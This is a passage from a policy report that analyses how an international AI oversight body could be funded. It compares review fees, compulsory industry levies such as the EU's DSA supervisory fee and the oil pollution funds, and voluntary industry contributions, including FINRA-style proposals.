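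The draft agreement also includes the Trump administration's industrial policy. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that companies would pay half the application fee if they ran at least one early clinical trial in the United States, and that only US-based firms would qualify for the small-business waiver. An international body would have to rule out such discounts, because every state with AI companies would want one.

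### The Clean Development Mechanism

The Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, had many customers but lost most of them almost at once. It gave projects in developing countries one carbon credit for each tonne of emissions they avoided. Companies in Europe and elsewhere bought the credits to help meet their own emissions limits. The UN charged projects 10 cents for each of the first 15,000 credits in a year and 20 cents for each further credit, and it collected an advance payment at registration. A project that earned 100,000 credits a year would pay $18,500.

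While prices were high, hardly anyone had reason to avoid the fee. Credits traded at around €20 in mid-2008, so those 100,000 were worth about €2 million. By the end of 2012 the price had fallen below €1, and many owners stopped asking for credits. At 50 cents, the 100,000 credits would have brought in €50,000, from which the owner would have had to pay the UN its fee and an outside firm to verify the emission cuts.

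The recession had left European companies with more emission permits than they needed, and the European Union had decided to accept credits from projects registered after 2012 only if the projects were in the least developed countries. Developers rushed to register before the deadline. Registrations passed 3,000 in 2012, then dropped to a few hundred in 2013. Fee income peaked just before the market disappeared, and the scheme's administrators had to cut staff and draw on the surplus they had built up.

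The UN could have run the scheme perfectly and still lost the money, because its income depended on a European rule it did not control. An AI body would face a similar risk if most developers sought its certificate to comply with one large market's law. Its income would be safer if several large markets required the certificate.

### Review deadlines and drug safety

Drug companies got review deadlines in return for paying fees. The FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications for novel drugs within about 12 months of submission, and on 90 percent of urgent ones within eight. It can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, and it charges the application fee at submission, whatever it decides later. Yearly fees apply only to approved medicines, but they give the FDA little financial reason to approve more, because Congress fixes the total first and another approved drug mainly lowers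 the fee on each of the others.

The best-known evidence that the arrangement affects safety is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before deadlines once the fee law took effect. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

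FDA staff replied in the journal that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that corrected data did not support the conclusion. Carpenter's team revised its data and found weaker effects but maintained that there was a problem. In 2012 he and three other colleagues published a larger analysis in the American Journal of Political Science, which again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems.

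None of these studies was an experiment. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with doubtful safety records, so those drugs could reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which should also have been difficult cases. The evidence makes it fairly likely that deadlines rush some decisions, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The studies didn't test whether taking companies' money biases reviewers, and a regulator funded by taxpayers could face the same deadlines.

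Defenders of the system argue that slow reviews also harm patients. The FDA says fees have played an important role in speeding up approvals. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviewing a new drug took an average of more than 29 months in 1992, while the median approval now takes 12 months for standard applications and eight for urgent ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, compares an average with a median and gives fees all the credit, but the improvement is too large to be a statistical accident. The medians match the deadlines, which suggests that reviewers still use most of the time they have.

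BIO (2026), which represents biotechnology companies and helped negotiate the new agreement, argues that fees do not change safety standards or force the FDA to take shortcuts. Fees do not change the legal standard, but Carpenter's findings concern how well reviewers apply it under time pressure. The draft agreement might relieve some of that pressure because, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), it includes a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline.

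An AI body should therefore use fees to hire staff, but not let those who pay them negotiate its timetable. Its member states could set target review times after a public consultation and let reviewers extend them if they publish a reason. A backlog would still be dangerous, because governments would come under pressure to let models through without a review.

### Why AI reviews are a harder case

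An AI body would have few customers, and some would be very large. If one developer submitted eight of the 25 models, it would pay $8 million, almost a third of the fee income. The body could cope with losing that income if fees made up only a sixth of its budget, but not if they made up nearly all of it, as they do at WIPO.

Those customers would also be in more of a hurry than drug companies. A medicine can sell for many years after approval, but a frontier model may have a successor within months, so a 12-month review could outlast the model's commercial life. A $1 million fee is less than an hour's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year from AI, and such a company would gladly pay several times as much for a faster decision. The body should not sell faster decisions, because doing so would give its reviewers a financial reason to rush reviews of its richest customers' models.

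The hardest problem is that a developer may decide not to submit its model. A drug company cannot legally sell a new medicine in the United States without approval. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists describes CAISI, the American AI testing centre, as working through voluntary agreements with developers. If a voluntary review costs $1 million and might produce bad publicity, the developers with the most worrying models have the most reason to avoid it. The body would then lose the fee and, more seriously, information about those models.

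Some developers might pay voluntarily for a certificate that helped them win customers or cheaper insurance. Governments could encourage this by refusing to buy uncertified models. But only a legal requirement would make the income dependable, because a developer that did not sell to governments could ignore the rule, and an insurer might accept a cheaper certificate from a private tester.

States could pass such a law even if they had no frontier developers of their own. They could require a review before any company offered a model in their markets, as American drug rules do for foreign manufacturers. A large group of states could probably make this work. If a small country tried it, developers might withhold their models instead, which would bring in no fees and annoy the country's own businesses.

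A requirement that applied only at release would also miss models that developers use internally. The law could instead require a review when a company trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or before employees use the model. Developers should pay the international body directly, so that the money never enters a national treasury, where a legislature could withhold it.

### What to charge for

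A fee suits a service when a particular company needs it, the oversight body can roughly predict when, and the body can withhold it until the company pays. Much of an inspectorate's work does not meet all three conditions.

| Activity | Charge a fee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a model before release | Yes, if the law requires it | The developer needs the result to enter the market |
| Second review after a failure | Yes | The developer caused the extra work |
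| Scheduled inspection for a data centre's certificate | Yes | The operator wants the certificate and can book the visit |
| Approval of private testing firms | Yes | The firms can earn money from the approval |
| Surprise inspection | No | The body must be free to choose the site and date |
| Incident response | No | A bill would discourage companies from reporting |
| Standard-setting | Mostly no | Everyone benefits, including companies that would not pay |

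The FDA, by contrast, lets a company whose drug is refused resubmit the application without paying again, which removes one reason for the company to dispute the refusal. An AI body could compromise by including one resubmission in the original fee and charging for any after that.

Fees for surprise inspections are a bad source of income even if companies can afford them. A body that earned money from each visit would be tempted to inspect wealthy companies more often than risky ones, and a company could dispute the bill to delay the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for charging the inspected party, as it requires states that possess chemical weapons to pay for verification of the weapons' storage and destruction. But those bills go to governments, mostly for work that both sides can plan well in advance.

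The body needs money for incident response before any incident occurs, because it must keep specialists available through quiet months. The Federation of American Scientists wants its enlarged testing centre to evaluate models, provide emergency assessments and carry out basic safety research, and it proposes to fund all three through appropriations.

The body could raise a little money by selling its standards, as the International Organization for Standardization does. But a body that wants every developer to follow its safety rules has good reason to publish them for free.

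## Compulsory levies on the AI industry

Review fees would bring the hypothetical body about $25 million a year, and only from companies that needed a service. A levy would also reach developers that never submit a model. The basic calculation is short:

yield = rate × base

A levy's base is the quantity to which its rate applies, such as sales or electricity use. A rate of 0.1 percent on $10 billion of sales raises $10 million.

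An international body cannot tax companies, so its member states would have to do it. They would agree on the tax base and rate in a treaty, and each would pass a law requiring companies in its territory to pay. Normally a national tax office would collect the money and the government would pass it on. A legislature could withhold the money at that last step, so the law would need to permanently authorize the government to transfer it, or require companies to pay the body directly.

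### Choosing the base

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University survey of options for American policymakers, lists ten ways to tax data centres, two for chips, three for data, ten for AI companies and their products, and four for employers that automate work, along with five general tax reforms. The survey covers local, state and federal budgets, but an oversight levy would require the same choice of what to tax. Six tax bases are realistic for such a levy.

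| Base | Measurement | How companies could avoid it | Stability | Who probably pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Companies already report it in audited accounts | Moving profit to low-tax countries | Poor, and zero in a loss-making year | Mostly shareholders |
| Revenue | Easy for a company that sells only AI, hard for a conglomerate | Bundling AI with other products | Fairly good | Mostly customers |
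| Capital spending | Listed companies report the total, but not always the AI share | Leasing equipment instead of buying it | Poor, because companies cut investment first in a slump | Investors, then customers |
| Chips sold | Easy, with few sellers and an invoice for each sale | Designing chips in-house, or smuggling | Uneven | Chip buyers, then their customers |
| Computing used | Hard without access to data centre records | Under-reporting, or moving work abroad | Fairly good | Cloud customers |
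| Electricity | Easy, because utilities meter it | Generating power on site | Good | Cloud customers |

A levy on profits would miss the companies that an inspectorate would watch most closely, although profit looks the fairest base because it tracks ability to pay. Ramzanali notes that three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The levy would fall instead on the profitable companies that sell the infrastructure or distribute the products, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

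Some possible bases for a levy are hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the American Action Forum think tank, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He had the same doubt about tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, so two companies could owe different amounts for the same sentence, and either could cut its bill by using longer tokens. Electricity is much easier to measure, but meter readings don't show whether a data centre is training a frontier model or streaming films.

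Economists have a separate worry about taxing chips and data centres. Bond Case Briefs' *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026) summarises work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who want governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI equipment that businesses use to produce other things. A tax on equipment raises the cost of everything made with it and discourages investment. That is a good reason not to finance a welfare state from a chip tax, but it matters much less for a levy that adds a few dollars to the price of a chip.

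Revenue and chip sales are the strongest candidates for what an oversight levy should be charged on. A chip levy would have to be collected from only a few companies, but it would miss the chips Google designs for its own use unless the law also covered those. Developers would pay a revenue levy directly, but a company that trained a dangerous model and sold nothing would owe nothing. States could address that by adding a flat charge for any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. If 20 developers each paid $500,000, the charge would raise $10 million, and the revenue levy would raise the rest of the oversight body's budget.

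### The rate for $50 million a year

Suppose the hypothetical body wants to raise $50 million a year, a third of its permanent budget, from a levy. Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that pace, its data-centre revenue would be about $431 billion a year. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at the same pace. The last two rows of the table use assumed round numbers.

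| Base | Size over a year | Levy needed for $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data centre sales | $431 billion | 0.012% |
| Nvidia's net profit | $261 billion | 0.019% |
| Anthropic's revenue, if it paid alone | $68 billion | 0.07% |
| Anthropic's profit | None | No rate would work |
| Capital spending on AI | $500 billion (assumed) | 0.01% |
| Electricity for 10 gigawatts of AI data centres | 87.6 billion kilowatt-hours (assumed) | 0.06 cents per kilowatt-hour |

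Nvidia's rate would add less than $5 to the price of a $40,000 chip. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the quarter, mostly from an accounting charge. It also made an operating loss, so a levy on either net or operating profit would have raised nothing from the company.

These rates would be sufficient only if the levy covered the whole base, which for Nvidia and Anthropic would require an American law. If the United States stayed out, other states could still charge for chips delivered to their territory. If those deliveries made up a tenth of Nvidia's data centre sales (about $43 billion), the rate would have to rise to 0.12 percent, or about $46 on a $40,000 chip, which buyers would hardly notice.

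A fixed rate would make the body's income as unsteady as the industry's. Nvidia's total revenue doubled in a year. If data centre sales grew as fast, a rate that raised $50 million in the first year would have raised $100 million in the second. After a 30 percent fall in sales, the rate in the table would bring in $35 million. Fixing the total and recalculating the rate each year would be better. The European Union already does this for large online platforms.

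### The EU's supervisory fee

The Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022, puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission supervises these services and must recover the cost from their providers each year. The charge is called a supervisory fee in EU law, but it counts as a levy here because companies cannot decline supervision.

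The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2023) sets out the steps. By 30 June the Commission publishes an estimate of next year's costs. It divides that total among the platforms in proportion to their users and to the number of days in the year that each was subject to the rules:

platform's share = total cost × (its users × its days) ÷ (sum of users × days for all platforms)

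The Commission then caps each company's payment at 0.05 percent of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. It divides any amount above the cap among the companies still below their own caps, and repeats this until the full amount is allocated. Companies receive a provisional bill by 30 September, have two weeks to object, and must pay by 31 December. The money goes only to supervision, and the Commission receives it the year before spending it.

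In a hypothetical example of the cap's effect, three platforms share a cost of €50 million. A has 200 million users and a profit of €100 billion, B has 200 million users and makes a loss, and C has 100 million users and a profit of €24 billion.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by users | €20 million | €20 million | €10 million |
| Cap | €50 million | Zero | €12 million |
| After sharing out B's €20 million | €33.3 million | Zero | €16.7 million |
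| Final bill, after C reaches its cap | €38 million | Zero | €12 million |

Company A pays almost twice its share by users, although Company B may give the supervisors just as much work. This happened in the first year of the DSA supervisory fee, when the Commission needed €45.2 million. Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) gave provisional figures showing that Amazon and X would pay nothing because they had made losses in 2022, although Amazon's revenue that year was $514 billion. Snap, which owns Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing either. Alphabet and Meta were due to pay about €31 million between them, more than two-thirds of the total. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reported that Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had complained that loss-making companies escaped the fee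 however much work they caused.

The Commission defended the cap as a measure of a company's general ability to pay. The cap is based on the whole group's profit, which is a sensible way to stop a company from shrinking its bill by putting a platform in an unprofitable subsidiary. But with a cap of 0.05 percent, the companies' combined profits must be at least 2,000 times the cost of supervision. To raise $50 million, an AI body that copied the rule would need payers with at least $100 billion in combined profits. It would raise nothing if it charged only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because they don't make a profit.

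The fee has worked well as a way of collecting money. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024, according to Euronews (2025), and €54.8 million in 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records that every company paid the 2025 bill on time. The Commission hired staff later than planned, so it spent only €42.6 million of the 2025 fees. It must deduct the €15.7 million surplus from its 2027 cost estimate. A new AI body would probably also hire more slowly than planned, and companies would object less to an overestimate if they knew they would get the difference back.

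### The September 2025 judgments

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 bills at the EU's General Court, which ruled for both on 10 September 2025. TikTok had objected to the user count, the cap and the Commission's shifting of unpaid amounts to other companies. The court annulled TikTok's bill on a narrower ground and did not rule on the cap or the shifted amounts.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal document. Platforms counted their own users in different ways, and some kept the details confidential, so the Commission used estimates from two outside data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each company's bill for the fee. The court accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone, but held that the user count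 was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee. The method therefore belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The Commission had bypassed that check by putting the method in individual bills.

The court did not order refunds because it had found no error in the obligation to pay and feared that immediate repayment could leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone. It kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, while the Commission corrected the method. The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and the TikTok judgment is also under appeal. The 12 months therefore had not started when the Commission reported in March 2026.

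By then the number of cases had grown from five to eleven, covering three years of bills, and Amazon, the retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined the challengers. The sums are small for most of these companies. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024 (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025). Companies will litigate over a levy they can easily afford, partly because a ruling affects every later year. An AI treaty should therefore contain the method of measurement itself and require companies to pay while a dispute continues. Otherwise, companies might sue in several member states and get conflicting rulings.

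### AI laws that charge for oversight

The EU fee now applies to an AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had 159 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo 2026). The obligations begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so ChatGPT enters the fee calculation in December. Because OpenAI makes a loss, the cap should reduce its fee to zero and shift its share to profitable companies such as its competitor Google.

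The Digital Services Act also covers the wrong activity for an AI inspectorate. It deals with the effects of a service on its users, but a developer could train a dangerous model that had no users. The EU's AI Act does regulate models, but as adopted in 2024 it does not charge their developers a comparable yearly fee.

New York may have come closer to a compulsory levy on AI developers. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets safety and reporting duties for large frontier developers. As amended, the law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and appears to let the department divide the office's costs among those developers, much as it does with the banks and insurers it supervises. The charge would fund New York's own work, not an international body, but it would show that lawmakers can charge developers for AI oversight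 without a general AI tax.

Most other American proposals have different aims. ITEP, a research group that favours progressive taxation, lists three: sharing the gains from AI more fairly, addressing its harms, and giving the public a stake in AI companies. A paper whose abstract appears on TaxProf Blog adds a fourth, paying for "regulatory capacity", and warns about measurement, activity moving elsewhere and harm to innovation. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026), published in *Time*, argues for a tax that would make the public a co-owner of AI. That may suit a government, but an inspectorate should not accept shares in the companies it inspects, because a damaging report would reduce the value of its shares.

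### The oil pollution funds

Companies already pay the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds directly under a treaty. The Funds pay for damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. The first fund began work in 1978, and about 120 states belong to its successor, the 1992 Fund.

The levy is charged on oil received by sea. Anyone in a member state who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil this way in a calendar year must contribute. Governments report the recipients' names and quantities to the secretariat. The member states' assembly decides how much money the fund needs, and the secretariat divides that sum by the total tonnage and invoices each company for its share. If the fund needed £20 million and companies received a total of 1.5 billion tonnes, the charge would be about 1.33 pence a tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million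 tonnes would owe about £133,000.

National law makes the invoice enforceable, but the money never passes through a national budget, so no legislature has to appropriate it and no finance minister can withhold it. A government is not normally liable if one of its companies fails to pay. Bypassing national budgets is the funds' most useful feature for the hypothetical body, because a levy that passes through one can turn back into an ordinary state contribution.

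The 1992 Fund collects from the companies that receive oil rather than those that produce it, so it does not need oil-producing states to join. The United States is not a member and runs its own fund. An AI treaty could similarly charge data centre operators in member states for the advanced chips they receive. Members would not need US permission to do this, but they could not charge for chips in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power.

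The oil funds also show how such a levy is likely to lose revenue. Their secretariat can invoice only the companies that governments report to it, and some governments have reported late or not at all. A supplementary fund, which pays for the largest spills, can refuse compensation to a state that has not filed its reports. An AI oversight body would have nothing as valuable to withhold. It would also need a steadier income, because it would have to pay inspectors every month, while the oil funds can raise large sums after a serious spill and very little in quiet years.

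The oil levy is also easier to justify to states than an AI levy would be. A coastal state that joins gets compensation if a tanker sinks off its shores. An AI inspectorate would reduce risk, but that benefit is harder to see, and states outside the treaty would share it.

### The shipping carbon charge

Governments have found it much harder to create a new international levy than to keep an old one. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that would have charged ships for emissions above two limits, one stricter than the other, both tightening over time. Ships would have had to buy "remedial units" at an initial price of $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one. The proceeds would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

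The framework still needed formal adoption. Before the October 2025 vote, the United States threatened countries with higher port fees, sanctions and a ban on their ships using American ports, according to S&P Global. Singapore proposed a delay, Saudi Arabia asked for a vote, and delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, as Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell recount. A White House spokesperson called the result "a massive win for the American people".

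After the year's delay, talks in London ended on 4 December 2026 without a deal, and the IMO never reconvened the session that was to vote on the framework. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reported that the rules could now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and that ships would first have to comply in 2030. Negotiations resume in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reported that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the later rules for verification and certification.

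Those talks will start from a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an option that would let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. The companies might keep the returns, so they could profit from missing their targets. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to commercially attractive projects and that small island states would be the last to benefit. AI companies might ask for a similar option, such as credit for their own safety research. States should refuse, because that research would not fund the oversight body's inspectors.

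According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), several delegations disputed the legal basis for compulsory contributions, arguing that they fall outside the part of the shipping treaty that governments were trying to amend. A new AI treaty could avoid this objection by including the levy from the start rather than adding it later.

The carbon charge was far larger than an AI levy of 0.012 percent would be. It was meant to change which fuels ships burn and would have raised billions of dollars a year, whereas the AI levy is not meant to change anyone's behaviour. But Washington objected to the principle of a global carbon tax as well as to the cost, and in 1999 Congress made payment of US arrears to the UN conditional on the UN not having taxed Americans. A small AI levy would probably meet the same opposition if it applied to American companies' worldwide sales.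 A charge that each member state imposed on business in its own territory would be easier to defend, although Washington might still threaten retaliation.

### Objections to a levy

Customers would end up paying most of a revenue or chip levy, a common objection to taxes on business. But AI services have more than a billion users, so even if developers passed on the whole $50 million, it would come to less than five cents per user a year. There is also a reasonable case that people who use AI should pay for its oversight before taxpayers who don't.

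Some levies would give companies more reason to relocate than others. A company deciding where to build a data centre can compare electricity taxes in several countries, and Ramzanali describes how American states already compete for data centres with tax exemptions. A levy on sales to customers in member states gives a developer no reason to move, because it would owe the same amount wherever it was based. As with compulsory reviews, a large group of states could enforce such a levy more easily than a small country could, and few companies would abandon a large market to avoid a charge of 0.07 percent.

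The Tax Foundation, an American think tank sceptical of special taxes on AI, argues that governments should not design tax policy for "outlandish AI technology scenarios". It prefers broader changes such as taxing consumption. The criticism is fair for taxes that assume AI will soon eliminate most jobs. An oversight levy assumes only that governments have decided to inspect AI companies and need to fund the inspections. General taxation could fund them, but the body would then depend on yearly appropriations again.

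A regulator whose income rises with the industry's sales may also become reluctant to restrict them. If inspectors recommended a pause in training that halved chip sales, a levy with a fixed rate would bring in $25 million a year less, a sixth of the body's budget. If the levy instead had to raise a fixed total, the rate would double to about 0.023 percent and the body would lose nothing. This protection would fail only if the industry shrank so far that the remaining companies could not reasonably pay, though the body would then also have less to inspect.

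If companies must cover whatever the body spends, its managers have little reason to economise. The EU limits this problem by publishing the estimated cost in advance, reporting what the Commission actually spent and crediting any surplus to later bills. The AI body's member states should also approve the total levy. They would have a direct interest in keeping it down if their own dues rose with it, for instance under a rule that they contribute one dollar for every two from industry.

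## Contributions agreed with industry, gifts and endowments

A levy needs a new law in every state that collects it, but companies could start paying much sooner under a contract. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something close to this for an American standards body that would test the most capable models before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects its funding to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because it would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power.

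At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis gives no budget or formula for sharing costs, and he does not say whether payment would also be voluntary at first. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body to open "before year-end".

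### How FINRA raises its money

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which licenses American stockbrokers, writes rules for them and disciplines those who break them. It is a private non-profit funded by member fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it.

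FINRA takes in more than $1 billion a year from over 3,000 firms. Its main charges are a small percentage of each firm's gross revenue, a yearly fee for each registered employee and a tiny fee on each share sold. It also charges for licensing and for reviewing new offerings of securities. The mix steadies its income, because firms still pay the employee fees when trading is slow. FINRA also inherited a large investment portfolio, mostly from its predecessor's sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange. For years it drew on those reserves to cover deficits and hold fees down, and then it had to phase in a large fee increase between 2022 and 2024.

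FINRA's fees are closer to a levy than to a voluntary contribution. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a broker that refused to pay would lose its business. The body Hassabis proposes would have no similar power over developers until its tests became a condition of selling in the United States. It would also have perhaps a dozen payers, so losing one large company would hurt it far more than losing a hundred small brokers would hurt FINRA.

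### The White House draft and the companies' own version

The Trump administration took up the idea within days. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that officials were considering an independent regulator with industry input. 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg story, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the plan and that the regulator would report to the SEC.

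Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

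Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards authority without government oversight. In late September, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not decided who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself. Neither Stan nor 李 reported a budget or a rule for dividing the costs.

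On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, and he still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is a further sign that no law will soon make anyone pay, so Meta could stay out of the new authority, pay nothing and go on releasing models. That is a real possibility, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Critics also call self-regulators opaque and unaccountable, a complaint that *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) acknowledges before backing a self-regulator for AI.

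An American authority could make an international one harder to fund, because companies that already paid for tests at home would ask why they should pay again abroad. The two bodies would have to share results, or the international body would have to charge only for work the American one did not do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would prefer a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. From its first day, the agency could block a release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in comparing his plan with Hassabis's. It would gain legal authority sooner than Hassabis's body, but it would have all the budget risks of the State Department or the FDA. Taxes on air tickets and fuel pay for most of the FAA's budget, but Congress still has to appropriate the money, and air traffic controllers worked without pay during the 2025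 shutdown.

Amodei's approach also relies on some private money. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each frontier developer would engage at least one independent evaluator to review its risk reports, and governments and industry would ensure that evaluators had funding. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Even under that system, developers would pay their own evaluators.

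### A pooled fund for assessments

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose to break that link by pooling the money. Each leading company would pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none came to depend on one developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. Having a separate non-profit run the fund would also help address antitrust problems that could arise when competitors pool resources.

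In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie put the yearly contribution at $10–50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19–100 billion. The largest companies spend much more now. The table applies the same rate to the spending plans that three of them announced in early 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $100 million |
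| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $88–93 million |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $58–68 million |
| Total | $490–520 billion | $245–260 million |

These three companies could cover the hypothetical body's permanent budget of $150 million with about $100 million to spare. The figures are too high for the fund as proposed because they include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If AI accounted for three-quarters of the total, the fund would still raise enough, about $190 million.

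The bigger difficulty is deciding who should pay. If contributions were based on the computing a company owns, OpenAI and Anthropic could owe little because they rent much of theirs from cloud companies, while Amazon would pay for data centres that Anthropic uses. Counting rented computing as well would charge both owner and tenant for the same machines. A fairer agreement would charge whoever trains a model for the computing used, whether owned or rented. The fund would then need to see cloud contracts, which companies usually keep confidential.

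Contributions would also grow with the industry, whether or not testing became more expensive. Koivula and Tlaie count this as an advantage, since more development should mean more to assess. But a company whose bill doubled in a year would have good reason to leave a voluntary scheme. Fixing the total for five years, and using capital spending only to set each company's share, would let companies plan for their contributions.

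The AI Safety Fund gives some idea of what companies pay voluntarily. It has had a little over $10 million since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The money came from the Forum's four founding members and from philanthropists, and it pays for research grants. One year of contributions at Koivula and Tlaie's rate would be about 25 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because nobody asked them to finance an inspectorate in 2023 and public pressure has grown since. Even so, three companies could easily afford contributions at that rate but have never paid anything close to it.

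### Flu samples and genetic data

WHO has an older agreement with industry that does bring in money. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's network of laboratories. Foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines, which Indonesia feared it would not be able to buy. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

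Companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests and use WHO's flu laboratory network together pay $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs as WHO estimated them in 2010. The companies worked out how to divide this sum, based mainly on their sales of flu products. WHO spends most of the money on laboratories and disease surveillance, especially in poorer countries, and keeps some for responding to a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive samples of potential pandemic viruses also sign contracts promising WHO a share of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic.

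WHO has generally collected close to the full $28 million, although no tax law requires payment. Flu viruses change constantly, so manufacturers need new strains from the network every year, and no company could replace the network's laboratories in more than 100 countries. The payers are also few and easy to identify. A large manufacturer would lose far more from a dispute with the organisation that recommends what should go into its next vaccine than from paying the contribution.

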